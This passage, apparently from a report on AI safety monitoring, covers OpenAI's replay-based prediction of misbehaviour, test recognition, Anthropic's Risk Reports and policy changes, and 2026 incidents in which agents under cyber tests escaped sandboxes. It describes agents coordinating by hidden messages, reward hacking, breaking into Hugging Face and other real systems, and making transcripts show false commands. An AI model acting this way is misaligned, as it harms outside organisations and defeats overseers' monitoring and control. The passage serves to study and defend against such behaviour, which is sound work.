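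Such awareness threatens external validity. Suppose a model deceives users in 2% of the conversations it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.02%, a hundredth of the true figure. If it recognises only 5%, they will measure 1.9%. In the first case, adding more test questions would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate.

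Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of conversations and tasks as real use or tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests. Its reasoning suggested it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because users were trying out the chatbot or wanted help with schoolwork. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests.

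A model that can detect a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. The researchers therefore also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about being in an alignment test. They found such remarks in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in the two groups of alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

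These results hold for ordinary conversations, but a replay contains few situations in which a model could do something drastic. If testers invent such a situation, the model may recognise it as a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared test runs with real coding sessions. When the test tasks resembled the staff's real work, the best model told them apart only 62% of the time. When the tasks gave models an opportunity for sabotage, models still identified them as tests more often than they did real sessions. Replayed conversations are therefore good evidence about everyday misbehaviour but much weaker evidence about rare sabotage.

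### Predictions compared with what users got

OpenAI's predictions can be checked against published outcomes, unlike most of the risk estimates in earlier cases. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 categories in the study by Williams and colleagues.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
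| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's most accurate prediction is in the first row. Replies in which the model misstated or invented a tool's results became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. Its largest error, in the last row, was an underestimate by a factor of 21. OpenAI reports that half the predictions across all the releases were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate.

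To find out why some predictions failed, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer a sample of conversations from its own real traffic. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real replies had to come from the simulation. Simulation flaws explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They mainly blame software that differed from the version serving real users, and say they have since fixed it.

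OpenAI also tested emotional reliance separately, in an adversarial test with simulated users. Bad replies fell from 4.7% with GPT-5.2 to 1.5% with GPT-5.4. The replay also suggested a slight improvement, but in real use the problem became about two and a half times as common. The three measurements are not strictly comparable, and users may have changed what they talked about between the two releases. Still, anyone deciding on the release from either test would have expected an improvement that monitoring did not find.

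Before a release, OpenAI usually tested models on "Challenging Prompts", real requests that had caused trouble for earlier models. Where a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replays correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts got wrong concerned extremism, where the models scored perfectly before and after each release, so the test could not show a change.

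A much simpler method was harder to beat. The researchers also predicted that every rate would stay as it had been for the previous model. They scored each prediction p against the number of cases K found in N real replies:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the actual count was less surprising given the prediction. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The average depends heavily on a few common faults. Excluding the fabricated-facts category would have given the simulation the better average, while excluding lying about tools would have left it much further behind.

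Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a method that predicts no change. The simulation came closer to the real rate than that method did in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. This is a reasonable defence, since a developer mainly wants warning of changes. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, so a developer cannot trust the simulation only in those categories.

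The researchers publicly registered their first predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The figures above come from this second set. They are a fair test of the method because the researchers had not seen the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the release. The March predictions did slightly worse on average than assuming no change.

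OpenAI has nevertheless begun to use the method before releases. In the GPT-5.5 card, it estimated that about 0.056% of the model's replies would break its harassment policy if no other safeguard intervened. The company calls the method experimental and says the estimates are sometimes significantly biased. This caution is appropriate because the method has correctly predicted some large changes and badly missed others.

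### Replaying the work of coding agents

Coding agent sessions are harder to replay than chats because agents edit files, run programs and contact other computers. Testers can't run an unreleased agent on live systems, since it could cause the harm they want to predict, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. They also usually can't reconstruct every system as it was.

Williams and colleagues used a second AI model to simulate the responses that an agent's tools would have given. To test how realistic the simulations were, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past examples of tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost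 the 50% expected from guessing.

They applied this to about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the simulation indicated that the new model would misbehave more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a similar simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

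### Rare failures

However realistic a replay is, it can miss rare failures. The first section mentioned a chatbot that had refused a hundred requests in a row, which left open whether it would comply with one in a thousand. A simple rule gives the limit. If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this chance to 5%:

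(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. If graders find no failures in 100,000 samples, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 100,000, which allows up to about 30,000 failures in a billion conversations. If the graders overlook half of all failures, the bound doubles, allowing up to about 60,000.

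Williams and colleagues used a stricter version of this reasoning when searching for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would reliably detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, allowed for up to ten unknown kinds, and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. With about 700,000 conversations, this gave a threshold of 0.00286%, or roughly 1 in 35,000. A kind of misbehaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, so it would be unlikely to appear fewer than ten times. The assumption about the audit is the least certain, because calculator hacking is the only real case that supports it.

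A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Missing it is a serious problem if the failure is a reply that encourages someone to kill themselves, though it hardly matters for mistakes in arithmetic.

The distress estimates imply that even a large random sample contains few relevant messages. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, 100,000 random messages include about 50 of them. A model that answers all 50 well could still fail in about 6% of such cases. OpenAI therefore still needs tests built from deliberately collected difficult conversations, even though scores on those tests don't indicate how often the model will fail in practice.

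Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. If a model failed in none of 5,000 conversations with suicidal signs, the upper bound on its failure rate in such conversations would be 0.06%. These conversations make up 0.05% of traffic, so the upper bound across all traffic would be 3 failures in 10 million messages. The calculation works only if the detector that selects the conversations finds a representative sample. If it misses people who only hint at their plans, the test provides little evidence of how the model treats them.

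### Private data, old conversations and outside checks

To protect privacy, OpenAI replays conversations only from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. Software removes names and other identifying details, and the company publishes only overall rates. The study of ChatGPT traffic also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and access through other companies' software. These exclusions are reasonable, but they may omit some of the conversations that matter most. For example, people might prefer to use a temporary chat to discuss a crisis or a crime.

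Removing details to protect privacy can also distort the results. OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but suspected that the privacy filter was causing false alarms.

Replay also relies on people asking a new model roughly what they asked the old one. This may not hold when usage changes. Requests for personal advice have grown, for example, and a sample from early 2024 would have contained few of them. New abilities can also attract new uses. A person who gets a different reply may also continue the conversation differently, which the replay cannot show because it stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several replies did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. They recommend using the most recent conversations available, since rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in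 use than from one model to the next.

Almost all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. The company writes the policies, chooses the categories, uses its own models as graders and decides what to publish. It has disclosed some unflattering results, including the 21-fold error and a copying mistake that had made the simulation look better than it was. But outsiders can't rerun the tests because they don't have the conversations.

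Williams and colleagues tested how accurately an outsider could make predictions using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average prediction was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Predictions this accurate are useful as a rough check on a company's claims but would rarely be enough to contradict them.

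OpenAI's graders also detect deception by reading the model's chain of thought, which the public cannot see. To find fabricated facts, for example, they look for statements that the model's reasoning indicates are false. OpenAI may be losing some of this advantage. It reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. If later models follow this trend, a fall in the measured rate of deception could mean either that they deceive users less often or that the graders catch them less often.

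## Anthropic: regular risk reports and investigations of misuse

OpenAI publishes most of its safety findings in system cards, one model at a time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes system cards, but it has promised to reassess its models together at regular intervals too. It made this promise on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3. The policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks and dates from September 2023. Anthropic has amended it several times since the rewrite, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

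### What a Risk Report must contain

Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months. The report must explain how Anthropic chose its threat models, describe them, and present test results and other evidence for each AI model covered. It must also describe Anthropic's safeguards and how well they work. It then assesses the risk that remains under each threat model and explains whether the benefits of Anthropic's AI models justify the overall risk.

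The policy sets capability thresholds for four dangers:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- helping well-resourced teams to develop new ones
- AI systems that could sabotage important work, such as the training or safety testing of their successors
- AI systems that dramatically speed up research, above all research on AI itself

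Anthropic must also disclose where its safeguards changed or departed from what its previous report described, and reconsider its decisions to let staff use new models between reports.

The August 2026 report contained an uncomfortable disclosure of this kind. Anthropic uses automated filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The error resembles that of the spinal implant maker in the first section, whose safeguard was weaker than described in its file. Anthropic published its first Risk Report while the filters were still off for these conversations, and the public learned of the gap about four months after it closed.

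A Risk Report describes the situation on a *coverage date* up to 30 days before publication. The report of 14 August covered the period to 15 July, so it did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released between those dates. System cards partly fill such gaps because they accompany new models. Anthropic must also publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

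Unlike post-market monitoring under the EU Code, Risk Reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. The company must include any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. The August report covered one such model, "Model 2", which Anthropic did not plan to release.

The interval between reports is a compromise between frequent and thorough testing. Until October 2024, Anthropic had to repeat its main tests every three months. It then disclosed that it had finished one round three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts. It extended the interval to six months because three months left too little time for thorough tests. The Risk Reports are about as frequent as the six-month updates under the EU Code.

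Anthropic sets out its plans for better safeguards in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap's goals are public but not binding, and Anthropic must list the ones it missed in each Risk Report. One goal was for its internal testing to find ways around the biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with what outsiders had found between April and September. The goal is good because it measures internal testing against an outside result, although Anthropic made the comparison itself.

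### Who reviews the reports

Anthropic's specialists write the Risk Report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect board members. The board and the trustees must approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

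At least 200 employees receive the full text, which gives people who know the systems a chance to object. Staff can also report suspected violations of the policy anonymously. But the chief executive, who also has to run the business, shares the final decision.

The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and also omits information outsiders would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the trustees can also request a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that they had not requested one for the August report and thinks they should next time.

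Anthropic has nevertheless invited some outside criticism. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, reviewed the part of the February report on automated research, where Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk could still be very low even if Anthropic's argument is weak. By May, METR (2026) had written an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

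### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Before the rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a simpler promise that the company would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. If a test showed that a model was too dangerous for the existing safeguards, the company had to stop until it had better ones.

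Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise from Version 3 because, it says, the danger to society depends on what several companies do. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic now promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second, strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models have good safeguards, and Anthropic must match them. Neither promise applies if a competitor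 is close behind and careless, which is when Anthropic would be under the most pressure to continue.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but objects that people had relied on the old promises. Breaking them, in this view, makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from a research centre on AI governance, is more favourable, since its analysts prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. They add that the effect depends on how Anthropic implements the policy and how other companies react.

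Both points are sound, but the change weakens the feedback loop. Under the old promise, Anthropic committed in advance to what it would do after a given test result. Now its response also depends on what it believes about its competitors, so the same worrying result may lead to a delay in one month and not in another. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, and it did so in November, as described below.

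### An espionage campaign outside the threat models

Anthropic also investigates accounts that seem to misuse its models. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to spy on companies and government agencies. The group had targeted about thirty organisations and broken into a small number. Anthropic said the agent did most of the work with little human direction.

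Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and improved the classifiers it uses to detect such attacks. Monitoring therefore led to a better safeguard, but it had much less visible effect on the threat models in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic rewrote that policy three months after reporting the campaign, yet none of its capability thresholds covers cyberattacks by people who misuse a model. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for automated research, but had not added one for cyberattacks.

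The campaign showed that an agent could carry out most of an attack, and the same skills could help someone sabotage an electricity company, one of the scenarios SaferAI modelled. Anthropic can reply that its policy deals only with catastrophes, which the theft of documents from a few organisations is not, and that it handles other misuse under different rules. A rule linking misuse investigations to risk analysis would require Anthropic to consider the possibility of such sabotage and publish its conclusion.

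Anthropic may have done so privately, in a Model Report for the AI Office under the EU Code. But the Responsible Scaling Policy does not require anyone to turn the campaign into a test for later models, so readers cannot tell from the policy whether the next Claude model was tested this way.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, changed more visibly. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage important work as "very low but not negligible". By April, it rated the misalignment risk from a newer model as very low but higher than before. It had seen the model misbehave to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions of that model had in rare cases hidden what they were doing. In August, the company raised the rating for high-stakes settings to "low",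 citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The system cards show the same change of wording. Anthropic rated overall alignment risk "very low" in the card for Claude Opus 5 in July, and misalignment risk "low" in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The higher rating may reflect what Anthropic had learned about its models and safeguards in general, rather than a greater danger from Opus 5.5. Anthropic had already adopted that rating in August, in a report on models that existed before Opus 5, shortly after disclosing that some of its models had broken into outside organisations during tests.

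The ratings also differ in scope. A system card is mainly about one model, while the Risk Report covers several, including the stronger Model 2, and what they could do inside Anthropic. The ratings could therefore differ even without any disagreement about Opus 5. To isolate the effect of the new evidence, Anthropic would have to rate the same model before and after the incidents.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the arguments meant to support the August rating as eight claims. Three of them are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. A break-in during a test is directly relevant to the last two of these three. Another claim, that the threat modelling is sufficient, is Anthropic's answer to the problem of scenarios that nobody has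 listed.

The structure helps because critics can challenge a particular claim. But the change from "very low" to "low" shows only that the risk estimate rose, not by how much. It could have gone from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, or to 1 in 100.

### A threshold with a number

The threshold for automated AI research is closer to a measurable forecast. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with AI plausibly accounting for much of the increase.

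Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress at the old rate in one year. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement in one year. Doubling each researcher's output might not achieve this, since research also depends on things such as computing power.

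In July 2026 Anthropic changed what counts as crossing the threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI tools bring it back to the old rate. Anthropic would not count this, even though AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. It argues that a steady rate gives less reason to expect further acceleration. The change is defensible, though it makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic published the change and its reason, so outsiders can judge them.

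METR then examined the rate of progress. Its researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data, staff interviews and results from unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This interval includes the threshold of 2, so the measurement does not show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

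Anthropic had reported a rate of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but was very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

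METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

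Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before it told investors, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the system card is about a single model and the statement to investors is about the direction of the company's research. But it is unclear whether outside review is now required, because the policy requires it only for reports that cover a model that has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic's decision rests on future models, a report on today's models might still not need outside review.

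Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is a much bigger step than changing a rating. However, pausing general release does not by itself prevent internal use, which is the most likely near-term setting for sabotage according to Anthropic's policy.

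### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can follow and date several revisions from the published record, and METR's reviews show that people outside the company can challenge its conclusions. The evidence behind the revisions is harder to examine. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had removed material, but the public has to trust METR's judgement on much of the rest.

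Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too. The second reason is serious, because publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the risk METR was studying. But Anthropic is also deciding which evidence the public sees about its own risk estimate.

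In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators. These evaluators could see revisions as they happen, including those that never reach a published report. McCandlish said that METR's assessment began well before this pledge and is separate from it, so the assessment is not the pledge's first result. No findings from embedded evaluators appeared to have been published by the end of November.

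## The 2026 incidents: AI agents under test reach outside systems

The break-ins that led to Anthropic's higher risk rating happened while the company was measuring its models' hacking skills. OpenAI had disclosed a larger attack of the same kind nine days before Anthropic reported the break-ins. In both cases, AI agents being tested to learn about their risks broke into real organisations' systems instead of the simulated targets they were meant to attack.

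### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, or "flag". To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI turned off the filters that stop its public products from helping with cyberattacks. It relied instead on *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in these sandboxes could install software through an internal package service.

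From 8 July, agents used this service to leave messages for one another and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. By 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Over the next two days they ran code on dozens of servers, collected credentials and copied private data. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and never planned to release, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with more safeguards, played a smaller part.

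OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

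Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but only because agents had moved on to OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and concluded that OpenAI's models had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

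### Why the agents attacked

The agents were *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. Many of them had tasks they could not solve. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

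(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The two investigations differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions, while METR concluded that they were mainly after clues about how the scorer worked. The difference affects how to design the next test, because keeping answers offline only addresses the theft of answers. If agents attack outsiders to learn how a test is graded, testers also need to remove impossible tasks or reward agents for reporting that they are stuck. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely in such cases,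 which is an appropriate remedy under either explanation.

OpenAI also found causes in the research model's training. As the training runs that led to this model went on, agents probed the systems around them more often, and some earned rewards by doing so. Agents also shared data with each other without permission more often. OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

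OpenAI is the only public source for these causes, because its agreement with METR excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to help analyse about 1,300 long transcripts.

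OpenAI could remove non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. In comments on an online copy, some readers argued that an inquiry on these terms is not independent. One wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US agency that investigates air accidents. METR also acknowledges that it considered whether its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

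### What OpenAI had assumed about the sandbox

OpenAI explains in its technical report that it designed the sandbox's controls mainly to prevent uncontrolled internet traffic and visits to prohibited sites. It balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. The design depended on two false assumptions: that blocking direct connections would keep agents off the internet, and that agents in separate sandboxes would work separately. In fact, all the agents could reach the same package service, and many used the same password for it.

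These assumptions may have been reasonable for weaker models. But a model that can find unknown flaws in software can also find them in the software that confines it. ExploitGym measures that skill, so the risk model for the test should have changed as scores rose.

Bringing out a model's full abilities in a test makes the problem harder, because testers remove safeguards and give the model more time to reason than customers get. After the attack, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products could make attacks more than 100 times rarer. A capability test may therefore be far more dangerous than the released product, and it needs stronger containment.

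### Warnings from May onwards

The technical report shows that agents had been behaving this way for about two months before the attack:

- On 8 May, an agent in training needed files it could not reach, and tried and failed to get online.
- On 12 May, another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet and used exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access.
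- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the package service. Responders found that someone had gained administrator rights, rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

The leaders who handled the crash did not know about the messages or did not grasp their significance. They repaired the damaged service, but within a day of the tests resuming, agents were online again through another flaw. The crash was a near miss in the EU Code's sense, and it should have made OpenAI reconsider whether it could still contain these agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed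 to act on them.

The delay also changed the research model, because OpenAI trained it while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet, and training rewarded some of what they did. The model could therefore become more dangerous while the warning went unanswered, unlike a catheter, which stays the same while its manufacturer considers a warning.

On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed earlier incidents with models its own staff were using. METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log every such incident and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with outside researchers.

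### Would better monitoring have stopped it?

Before the attack, OpenAI used AI monitors to read the reasoning of most of the coding agents its staff used and of models in many training runs, but not of the models in these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to make the monitors better at spotting such behaviour. The monitors' record on a different kind of misbehaviour would be more informative.

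An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody acted on the alert of 27 June. OpenAI has therefore changed its default response to the most severe alerts. Staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a trigger in the strict sense, a condition that obliges people to act. But OpenAI still has to decide which alerts count as most severe, and the alert of 27 June might not have qualified.

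Monitors also need reliable records. METR found that agents had learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained such substitutions, and all the substitutions it found were small trials. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but OpenAI should clarify this because its new safeguards rely on these records. In METR's transcripts, the agents did not seem to try to disguise their written reasoning, so reading it remains useful for now.

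### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April.

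In all six runs, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The test environment of its partner Irregular did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised each time that the company was real, but did not stop for that reason.
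- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

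In these incidents, models mistook real systems for part of a test and behaved worse as a result. The usual worry is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. This view fits much of what happened, since the models were following instructions under a false belief that Anthropic had given them. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after realising its mistake. Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

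Six runs in 141,006 is about 4.3 in 100,000. Before the review, Anthropic knew of no break-ins. If it had treated its unexamined records as showing none, the 3/n rule would have given an upper bound of about 2.1 in 100,000, half the rate it later found. The rule assumes that someone has examined each run and that the runs are independent, but four of the six involved the same exercise.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had found all three incidents, the earliest about three months old. The evidence had been in the transcripts since the tests ran. Anthropic informed Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

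### Pauses, and another escape in September

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused advanced training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards models for good results, on the latest models OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, two days after the company published its technical report. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

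Another case from before the July attack came to light in September. In June, OpenAI's agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI knew about this in August and reported it to the government in September.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan to prevent such escapes. OpenAI contained the incident and paused the training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security, barring internet access and having teams of AI agents try to break out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found more previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed.

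| Incident | Occurred | Detected | Disclosed | Changed test or safeguard | Changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
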